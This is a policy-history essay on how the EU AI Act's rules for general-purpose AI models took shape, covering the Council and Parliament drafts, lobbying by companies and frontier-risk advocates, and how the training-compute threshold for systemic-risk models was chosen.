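# Frontier-risk experts and advocates in the making of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

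## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and how EU laws are made

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU. Most of the law regulates how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a longer set of "high-risk" uses, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, whose makers must meet detailed requirements. The law also requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. Itَ places no duties on all other AI systems, which make up 85% of the total according to an estimate the Commission cites from the time of the proposal.

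A model such as the one behind ChatGPT fits badly into this scheme. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, attribute this to the lack of a specific purpose. The same model can write a poem, screen a CV and debug a program, so no single risk category suits it. The EU responded by adding a separate chapter with duties for developers of such models. The heaviest duties apply only to the most capable models, and the official reasons for them include the risks that AI could help with biological weapons and that humans could lose control over it.

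A fairly small group of researchers and campaign organisations had these worries and pressed for such rules. Companies, national governments, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and Commission officials worked on the same text for their own reasons. ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, surprised EU legislators and might have pushed them towards some kind of rule anyway. It is hard to establish how much the researchers and campaigners influenced the outcome, partly because the EU institutions settle the final wording of most laws in private.

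### How an EU law is made

Only the Commission, the EU's executive arm, can normally propose a law. Two bodies then amend the proposal and must adopt the same text: the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. In the Parliament, committees prepare amendments and the full Parliament votes on them. In the Council, national officials work through the draft article by article before ministers settle a common position. A text passes the Council with the votes of at least 15 governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The three largest countries cannot block a text by themselves, but they can if one other country joins them.

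The governments take turns chairing the Council's meetings for six months each, a role called the rotating presidency. Much of the presidency's power lies in drafting. It collects the other governments' objections and writes successive "compromise texts" to meet them. In a Council working paper from the later talks on amending the AI Act, for example, delegations typed suggestions and comments into a table beside the second presidency compromise text. Belgium backed a Spanish idea for a new ban but warned that it should not hold up everything else. The presidency also negotiates with the Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. Spain did so in the second half of 2023, when the rules for general-purpose models took their final shape.

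These negotiations, called trilogues, are closed meetings at which a few MEPs, the presidency and the Commission look for wording that both the Parliament and the Council can accept. They work from a table with three fixed columns for the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position and the Council's position. A fourth column holds the compromise text, which changes from meeting to meeting and contains most of what a historian would want. In its briefing *Transparency of the EU legislative process*, the environmental-law charity ClientEarth reports that 89% of EU laws were agreed through trilogues in 2014–2019 and complains that the public can see only the opening positions and the outcome.

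The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has asked the Parliament, the Council and the Commission to publish trilogue dates, agendas, four-column tables and the names of the politicians involved. In a later case, the Ombudsman relied on *De Capitani*, a 2018 judgment of the EU's General Court, to argue that people should be able to read every column of the tables while talks are still going on. In practice, the institutions have disclosed less than this. Outsiders learn about trilogues mostly from leaked drafts, reporters and participants who talk afterwards, often with an interest in how the talks are portrayed.

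Closed-door lawmaking also excludes some groups more than others. ClientEarth, which campaigns for openness, argues that a limited number of interested parties get privileged access while public-interest groups struggle to take part at all. It has industry lobbies in mind, but a well-connected AI safety organisation could also have such access.

The AI Act took a little over three years to go through these stages. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to the database European Sources Online. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council's vote, so only the Parliament had time to take it properly into account before the trilogues. Negotiators reached a deal on 8–9 December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues. General-purpose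 AI was among the most disputed subjects. The Parliament approved the agreed text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May.

Most changes to the Act have to go through the same process. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did so in about eight months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

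### The rules as they stand

The chapter on general-purpose AI depends on a few definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into many different products. The definition applies however the model is released, but it excludes a model that its developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. The model is the trained core of a finished product. In the Act's vocabulary, ChatGPT is an AI *system*, and the GPT model inside it is the *model*. A provider is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

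The European Commission's guidelines add a numerical threshold, which its *General FAQ* explains. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) typically needs about 10^23 FLOP on a large dataset. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a model above the threshold may still not count as general-purpose if its abilities are narrow. A firm that adapts another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

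The systemic-risk tier is a smaller class within this broad one. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that equal or surpass those the most advanced models have shown. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

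The definition is tied to the state of the art, so a model can be at the frontier one year and not the next. It is much less definite about which harms count. For examples, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The recital lists easier development of chemical or biological weapons and trouble controlling autonomous models alongside discrimination and disinformation on a large scale.

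The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter the tier. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators set this threshold in late 2023, and it is a hundred times the guideline figure for general-purpose models. The second is by the Commission designating the model as equivalent, whatever its compute. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

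Providers must notify the Commission themselves within two weeks of their model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to Article 52 as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page. In the same notice, a provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying on the day it informs the provider. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

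Every provider of a general-purpose model, in the systemic-risk tier or not, has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office and national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
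- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers who release a model as open source, publishing its weights and letting anyone use and change it, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four further duties for providers of models in this tier. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Article 55 does not specify which tests a provider must run, how much risk is too much, or whether outsiders must do any of the testing.

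Codes of practice fill that gap. Under Article 56, the AI Office can invite providers to help draw up a code, with support from academics, civil society and independent experts. This gives people with technical knowledge and an agenda an obvious opportunity to influence the rules. Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical norm written by a European standards body at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume at the outset that it complies. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus states that codes give no such presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding implementing act, so the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its view.

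The Code of Practice published in July 2025 is voluntary, but a provider that stays out of it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are good enough.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Article 113 delayed the article on fines (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), and the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, apply from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models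 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

### Who wanted rules for these models

Frontier-risk experts are researchers who study severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Advocates are organisations that campaign or advise on those harms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with roots in the United States, and The Future Society, a policy organisation, appear repeatedly in the Act's history. The two groups overlap, since researchers sign open letters and campaign organisations publish research.

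People with other concerns also wanted rules for these models. Gstrein and colleagues describe how European Digital Rights, other civil society groups and some academics objected that the original proposal treated AI as a matter of product safety and neglected fundamental rights. To a researcher on discrimination, a language model that repeats stereotypes in today's recruitment software is already dangerous, and the amount of compute used to train it matters little. Authors and publishers wanted to know whose work had been used as training data. The copyright policy and training-data summary required by Article 53 respond to that demand rather than to fears about engineered viruses.

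Other demands overlap. According to Gstrein and colleagues, who had help from Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, the Parliament's approach in 2023 was to deal with risks early in a model's development, whatever its eventual use. Early testing could catch language bias as well as failures of safety or cybersecurity. A group that called for model testing in 2023 might therefore have been concerned with either, and we can tell which only from its own documents.

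The Future of Life Institute, which lobbied over the law, also runs what are probably the most used website and newsletter on the Act. Lawyers, journalists and students who look up an article therefore often do so on the institute's site, artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anyone can check the legal text there against the official version, but it is harder to check how the institute chooses which news and analysis to pass on.

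### Three tests of influence

Campaigners like to take credit for laws, and their opponents sometimes agree with them, because a law is easier to attack if lobbyists wrote it. Neither side's claims are strong evidence on their own. Asking the same three questions about each case is a more reliable way to judge the campaigners' influence.

*Did the experts have access?* Access includes meetings with MEPs, seats on drafting bodies and jobs inside the institutions, many of which are recorded in registers and appointment lists. It is the easiest of the three to establish, but it proves the least because companies and governments had it too.

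A match between the text and what the experts asked for is evidence of their influence only if the request came before the draft. Otherwise, they may have endorsed what officials already planned. A match on a particular number or an unusual phrase is much stronger evidence than a match on "risk assessment", which people of all views were requesting.

*Is there evidence that the text would have been different without the experts and advocates?* Good evidence would be a clause that changed just after they intervened, or an official's account of why it changed, provided that no other explanation fits equally well. The usual alternatives are industry lobbying, the interests of member states, the work of MEPs and officials, and the shock of ChatGPT. The secrecy of trilogues makes this question especially hard to answer.

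In a 2023 position paper for the trilogues, cited by Gstrein and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute recommended that the category of general-purpose AI include "foundation models" and generative AI. The Parliament's text of June 2023 defined foundation models separately, but the final Act has only the general-purpose category. This matches the institute's request, but the paper alone is not evidence of access to the negotiators, since anyone can publish one. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that legislators may have chosen a broad definition because it is flexible. Both explanations could be true. Successive versions of the fourth column of the trilogue document might help to choose between them, though they do not record who asked for a change.

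## How general-purpose AI entered the bill, 2021 to June 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so it had no category for models without one. *A law for foundation models* (Zenner, 2023) attributes the gap partly to timing, because Commission officials prepared the law in 2019 and 2020, when such models were still niche. The officials also used the EU's standard approach to product safety, which works well for products such as toasters and toys.

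The gap mattered most to companies that buy models from others. A small European firm that built recruitment software on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements and take responsibility for training data it could not inspect. Zenner puts the fines for non-compliance at up to 4% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI would have had no such duties unless it adapted the model for a high-risk use itself.

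Zenner, who advised a Christian Democrat MEP, worried mainly about what this would do to small European businesses. In *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, the Mozilla Foundation called the same gap a "major loophole" for some of the world's largest technology companies, and was more concerned about biased output and disinformation. Neither argument depends on the extreme dangers that frontier-risk experts study.

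### The Council's drafts

Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021, and its draft was the first to mention general-purpose AI, which it proposed to exempt. After eighteen governments had sent written comments on the proposal, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, added an Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any requirement. But anyone who put such a system to a regulated use under their own name, or built it into a product with such a use, would count as the provider. The accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes, gives speech recognition, translation and video generation as examples. The exemption would therefore have covered ordinary translation software as well as the largest language models.

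France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced Article 52a with three new articles. A general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, or as part of a high-risk system, would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements:

- a process for managing risks;
- controls on training data;
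- technical documentation, which the provider would keep for ten years;
- information for users about what the system can do;
- adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Providers would check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. They would also have to give companies building high-risk products the information those companies needed to comply.

The French draft's requirements covered systems that "may be used" for high-risk purposes such as sorting job applications, which describes almost any capable language model. But a provider could avoid the requirements by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes. The provider had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if there was sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that noticed "statistically significant trends" of misuse had to act against them. The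 draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies, so the requirements would not have applied to a start-up with a very capable model. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* later described the French draft as regulating these models regardless of use, which omits the opt-out.

The French presidency explained that it wanted a better balance of duties between companies that supply general-purpose systems and companies that build high-risk products on them. The recital refers to a "fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Neither the explanation nor the new articles mention weapons, loss of human control or unusually capable models.

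The Council's position of December 2022 kept general-purpose AI in the law but postponed most of the rules for it. According to *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022), the high-risk rules would not apply to these systems directly. The Commission would first assess the likely impact and then specify how the rules should apply in an implementing act, detailed rules it adopts under powers in the main law. The position also kept the opt-out. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

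### The Future of Life Institute's early request and its funders

In August 2021, before any of these drafts existed, the Future of Life Institute recommended in its comments on the Commission's proposal that the law explicitly cover general-purpose systems. The timing is consistent with the institute having influenced the French draft, but the other evidence is weak. Three months after the institute's recommendation, the Slovenian presidency did the opposite of what it wanted. The French presidency then gave a reason for its draft that any company buying AI from a larger one could have supplied.

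The institute's funding has attracted more attention than its early drafting suggestions. In March 2023, Reuters reported, citing the EU's transparency register of lobbyists, that the institute was funded mainly by the Musk Foundation. It also named as funders the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge, a London charity linked to the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many prioritize reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2021, the institute had also received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

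Other organisations in the debate had closer ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, supported the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety, two research groups whose staff later signed a public appeal on the Act. These grants help explain how a small field could afford to follow a long and technical EU law. They are not evidence that anyone in the Council changed a draft because of the funding. Microsoft and Google could also easily outspend every group named here.

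### What OpenAI asked for

The best-documented lobbying from this period is OpenAI's, because a journalist obtained the Commission's records through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reports that three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, a month after the French draft. According to the official record, the employees feared the law would class general-purpose AI as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company did not say at the meeting what good regulation would look like.

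OpenAI responded in September with a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. The company argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It described its safeguards, such as a ban on generating images of specific people, and warned that the proposed wording might make all its general-purpose systems high-risk by default. Microsoft and Google similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies AI to a high-risk use.

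The white paper also contained narrower requests:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could falsely pass as authentic human work;
- let providers update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a lengthy new assessment;
- keep some minor uses in education and employment out of the high-risk category, such as drafting exam questions for a person to select from.

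The text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not include the amendment on human-seeming content or earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, said an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, added after the white paper, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views in 2022, that the bill had changed a lot since then and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

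The evidence of OpenAI's influence is better than that for the Future of Life Institute at the same stage, because OpenAI's meetings are on record and the text later matched its specific requests. But its white paper went to the Commission and the Council, and the Parliament left out the disputed amendment. Commission records would not normally show anything OpenAI said to MEPs. Microsoft and Google also wanted to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category, so OpenAI may have added little to existing pressure.

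OpenAI was still regulated, because the Parliament replaced the high-risk label for these models with a separate list of duties. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI supported the separate category, which had fewer requirements than high-risk status. On 31 March 2023, when the Parliament was already rewriting its text, OpenAI spoke to officials again. It demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and said that instructions could make the model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances.

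### The Parliament's text and the appeals of spring 2023

MEPs were close to agreement when ChatGPT became popular. It "brutally disrupted the debate", according to Euractiv's *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023). On 19 April, a meeting meant to finalise a political deal became a technical discussion of general-purpose AI, and the Parliament postponed the committee vote planned for 26 April.

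Two public appeals had come out in the weeks before this delay. The first was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in late March. It called on AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Elon Musk. The letter also asked governments for oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and for outside auditing.

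The second appeal came on 13 April from a group that the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, helped to lead. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that developers themselves must be responsible for their data and design choices. The brief based this argument on harms that models were already causing. Models had produced hate speech against minorities and reproduced private phone numbers and medical documents from their training data. A company that adapts such a model cannot easily remove these faults, because it usually has no access to the training data.

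Gebru and colleagues were especially critical of the Council's opt-out. They argued that it would let a large developer use a line in the instructions to pass all liability to customers with less money and information, much as privacy notices let websites claim that users have consented. They also warned against defining general-purpose AI too narrowly around chatbots, and against fixed benchmarks that companies could pass as a formality. They praised the Council's broad definition for including less fashionable technology, such as face recognition.

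The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* has 57 individual and institutional signatories. They include researchers on present harms and researchers on extreme risks, two groups that might be expected to oppose each other. Timnit Gebru, one of the lead authors, had attacked effective altruism in *Wired* in November 2022 for pushing a dangerous idea of AI safety. Yet Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and four people from The Future Society signed. Despite their different fears, the two groups agreed that developers should not be exempt. Because both publicly asked for models to be regulated at the same time, it is harder to credit either group with that basic decision.

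The timing also limits how much the brief could have influenced the Parliament's text. A Parliament working draft, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), is dated 14 April, one day after the brief. It already contained a full Article 28b on "foundational models" and marked its changes from a previous version. The drafters had evidently started before the brief came out, although the brief's authors may have talked to them earlier.

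The pause letter is a more plausible influence, at least on some details. It came out about two weeks before the draft, which defined "large training runs" as the production of powerful models using computing resources "above a very high threshold". The Parliament wanted a new AI Office, set up as an independent EU body, to issue guidelines on where that threshold lay and "record and monitor known instances" of such runs. Providers would also report the computing power and time used to train each model in an EU database.

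These clauses look much more like the letter's request to track computing power than like anything in the AI Now brief or the Council's drafts. The draft also required "corrigibility", a term that researchers on loss of control use for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. A consumer lawyer or a software lobbyist seems unlikely to have suggested that word, but the draft does not record who proposed it, and the drafters could have read the research themselves.

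On 17 April, three days after the date on the draft, twelve MEPs replied to the pause letter with one of their own. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming statements but shared its central concern about the speed of development. They promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act, rather than a pause, and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a summit on powerful AI. The reply shows that the pause letter had reached the people writing the law, but it is much weaker evidence that the letter caused the promised rules, since the working draft already contained them.

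The April draft would have required providers to collect the name, address and identity document of every company building on their model, and to check by random samples what those companies were doing with it. These requirements were not in the text that the two lead committees agreed on 11 May. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

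Article 28b in the Parliament's position covered foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, and Zenner describe the main duties. Before release, a provider would have to:

- work out, with help from independent experts, what harm the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment or to democratic institutions and the rule of law, and reduce that risk;
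- examine its data sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet environmental standards;
- write documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

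Unlike the French draft, this list applied regardless of which uses the provider said it permitted, so it met the main demand of the AI Now brief's signatories. It also applied equally to every foundation model, from the largest commercial system to a small open-source one. Zenner calls the article "the result of a first brainstorming at the end of the political negotiations" and considers its wide scope the biggest problem, because only rich companies could easily bear the cost. Many businesses agreed. In June, more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that the text would leave Europe behind the United States. An adviser to the French start-up Mistral helped to organise the letter. Later that year, negotiators replaced the single list with two tiers.

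Advocates of stricter rules were not satisfied either. Article 28b called for providers to involve independent experts but relied on an internal quality system. The Future of Life Institute (2023) devoted a chapter of its July position paper to third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks compliance. Zenner expected outside oversight to be among the most heated subjects of the trilogues.

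### How much ChatGPT explains

General-purpose AI entered the bill a year before ChatGPT was released, first as an exemption and then, from May 2022, as a set of duties. The governments' ambassadors agreed the Council's final position on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release, and ministers adopted it in December. The Council would therefore have entered the trilogues with a text that covered these systems, though weakly, even if ChatGPT had never appeared.

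Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a similar distinction in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*. She said that attention to generative AI gave the clause "greater visibility", but that it would already have exempted many kinds of AI without a particular purpose. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* had pointed out the Slovenian exclusion when few people outside the field had used a language model.

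ChatGPT explains more about what the Parliament did. The delay in April, the separate article for foundation models and the special duties for generative ones all followed its success. It made the old concern about supply chains easy to understand, since millions of people had now used a model with no fixed purpose. It also gave MEPs a reason to reopen the subject, when they might otherwise have settled for something close to the Council's position.

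The older argument about fairness between companies also continued. A Council of the EU note from the trilogues describes both the Council's Article 4b and the Parliament's Article 28b as attempts to distribute responsibilities more fairly along the value chain. Duties to document a model and help its buyers follow from that aim, and demands for summaries of copyrighted training data follow from the popularity of generative AI. Neither explains why a Parliament draft referred to corrigibility or included a task for an EU office to monitor large training runs. Contact with frontier-risk experts or their writing is the most likely explanation for those few clauses, although no official has confirmed it in the documents from this period.

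## The two-tier system and the compute threshold, October to December 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the negotiators replaced the Parliament's single list of duties for every foundation model with two tiers: light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. They chose the amount of compute used to train a model as the way for companies to tell which tier it belonged to. Drafts from these months show when most of the decisions were made, to within a week or two, but rarely show which person or institution was behind a change.

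### The first proposals for tiers

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, released on 27 September 2023, proposed three tiers of duties. More than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have the fewest duties, about 14 providers of general-purpose models would have more, and about ten providers of cutting-edge models would have all of them. The organisation argued that the generality of a model's capabilities is a good guide to its risk, and that training compute could stand in for generality until better measures existed. Developers already track compute because it is a major cost, so they would know in advance which duties to expect.

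The idea of tiers reached the trilogue a week later. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays press reports that the Commission orally proposed a plan on 2 and 3 October. Good practices such as documentation and testing would apply to all foundation models. Those with "significant impact" might also undergo evaluations or third-party audits. One Commission source said the threshold was "not yet clear", and another said "size could be a criterion".

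Open Future, a group with no particular focus on extreme risks, thought the plan resembled its own July paper on supporting open-source developers. Open Future could therefore claim as much credit for the two tiers as The Future Society could. The two tiers were also an obvious compromise between the Parliament, which wanted duties for every model, and the Council, which had postponed most of its rules.

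The Spanish presidency put a version in writing in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 17 October for the next trilogue. Its three tiers appear in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by an industry association and three AI companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha:

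- all foundation models would have transparency duties;
- "very capable foundation models", which the law would identify by training compute, would also undergo adversarial testing by approved outsiders;
- general-purpose systems in wide use, which the law would identify by their number of registered users, would form a third group.

Among the known negotiating texts, this is the first to separate tiers by compute. It came three weeks after The Future Society suggested the same measure for the same purpose, so that suggestion may have influenced it. But the Parliament's April working draft had mentioned a "very high threshold" of computing resources, for monitoring large training runs, so at least some negotiators already knew of the idea. The user-based tier probably came from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives the strictest duties to the platforms with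 the most users.

### What companies had against compute

In a statement, the European AI Forum rejected the compute criterion outright. It saw no correlation between the number of operations and a model's capabilities, and it expected any fixed figure to need constant updating and to be easy to evade. It also confused the total number of operations with operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. The signatories wanted to divide models by openness instead. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

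Google made more developed objections in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a non-paper from October 2023. The company accepted that larger models tend to be more capable when the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, but developers change all of these constantly. Small models such as Mistral 7B had performed surprisingly well, and developers can use distillation to train a small model to imitate a larger one. Two models trained with the same compute can also differ greatly in safety if only one developer has checked its data and tested the resulting model.

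Google compared a compute threshold to inspecting how a factory builds a car when a crash test would be more informative. If the law had to include an extra tier, the company wanted to define it by performance on benchmarks and evaluations, and to leave the details to voluntary codes. It admitted that these tests were still "very nascent". This was a serious weakness in the proposal, because developers in 2023 could count training operations but had no agreed way to test whether a model was "very capable".

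Google was equally opposed to counting users. It argued that millions of people might use a model for trivial tasks, while a few malicious users could do great harm. Frontier-risk experts would have agreed, since a biological attack might need only one user.

### Talks in November

At the trilogue on 24 October, negotiators seemed to have settled on a tiered approach. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* notes that the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules and that the stricter duties would mainly affect leading providers, most of them outside Europe. In early November, the presidency circulated a draft of those duties for "high-impact" models. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) explains that under this draft the Commission alone would investigate providers, and it could demand access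 to their models. Internal or qualified external teams would carry out adversarial tests.

The draft still needed a definition of "high-impact". Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiators, proposed four preliminary criteria and firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. The criteria were the amount of training data, the number of parameters, training compute and performance on benchmarks.

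The talks then stalled because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. On 19 November, the Commission circulated a possible compromise that kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks.

During this pause, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models argued against relying on compute. *Drawing Lines* (Bommasani 2023) granted that people know how to measure compute and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But research on scaling had shown only that compute predicts how well a language model guesses the next word. Nobody had shown that it predicts results on risk tests, let alone effects on society. A threshold high enough for the leading language models would also miss image generators, which people were already using to make pornography. And methods that take little compute,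 such as training a model on human feedback, can change its behaviour a great deal.

Bommasani preferred to measure impact, as the Digital Services Act does; its top category starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Because the public rarely uses a foundation model directly, regulators would count the applications built on it or the users of those applications. Companies registering a high-risk system could declare which models it depended on. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM turned this into a compromise proposal with two tiers. The law would base the upper tier on demonstrated impact, and the AI Office would set the threshold later. Providers in that tier would have to test their own models, admit outside auditors and report harms.

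Bommasani acknowledged that a model's impact becomes visible only after it has been on the market for some time, too late to affect how its developer builds it. The delay matters less for harms that grow with use, such as discrimination by recruitment software, because a regulator that waits for evidence of use may still prevent most of the harm. But a model that could help someone make a virus is dangerous from the first day. People who worried most about that kind of danger had a strong reason to prefer a compute threshold, and officials who wanted a rule that companies could apply before release had a practical reason to prefer it too.

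### How 10^26 became 10^25

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Bommasani gives the order's thresholds as 10^26 FLOP for models in general and 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological data. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues had also suggested 10^26 in a paper on frontier AI regulation.

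The Spanish Council presidency's draft of 28 November used the same number. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded "10~26", evidently a misprint for 10^26. A model could also enter the tier by having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The order published four weeks earlier, or the research behind it, was very probably the source of the compute threshold, because the match is so specific.

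Eight days later, the figure was 10^25. It appears in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a text of 6 December on which the negotiators worked in their final session. That text is already close to the law:

| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
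| Reach of 10,000 business users | Enough to put a model in the tier | No longer a separate route | One factor in Annex XIII when the Commission designates a model |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |
| When the provider must notify | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | Within two weeks of meeting it or of learning that the model will | As on 6 December |

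Annex XIII of the final Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. The list includes all four of the MEPs' criteria, along with the types of input and output a model handles, its autonomy and its number of users. Article 51 also includes benchmarks as a way to assess high-impact capabilities.

Some of the changes can probably be traced to a particular party. In its November note, the presidency said it intended to insist on implementing acts, which give national governments more control, but might have to make concessions to the Parliament. The switch to delegated acts, which the Parliament can veto, looks like one of those concessions. Google wanted the user-based tier removed and mostly got this, along with a large role for codes of practice and a mention of benchmarks, but it failed to get compute removed.

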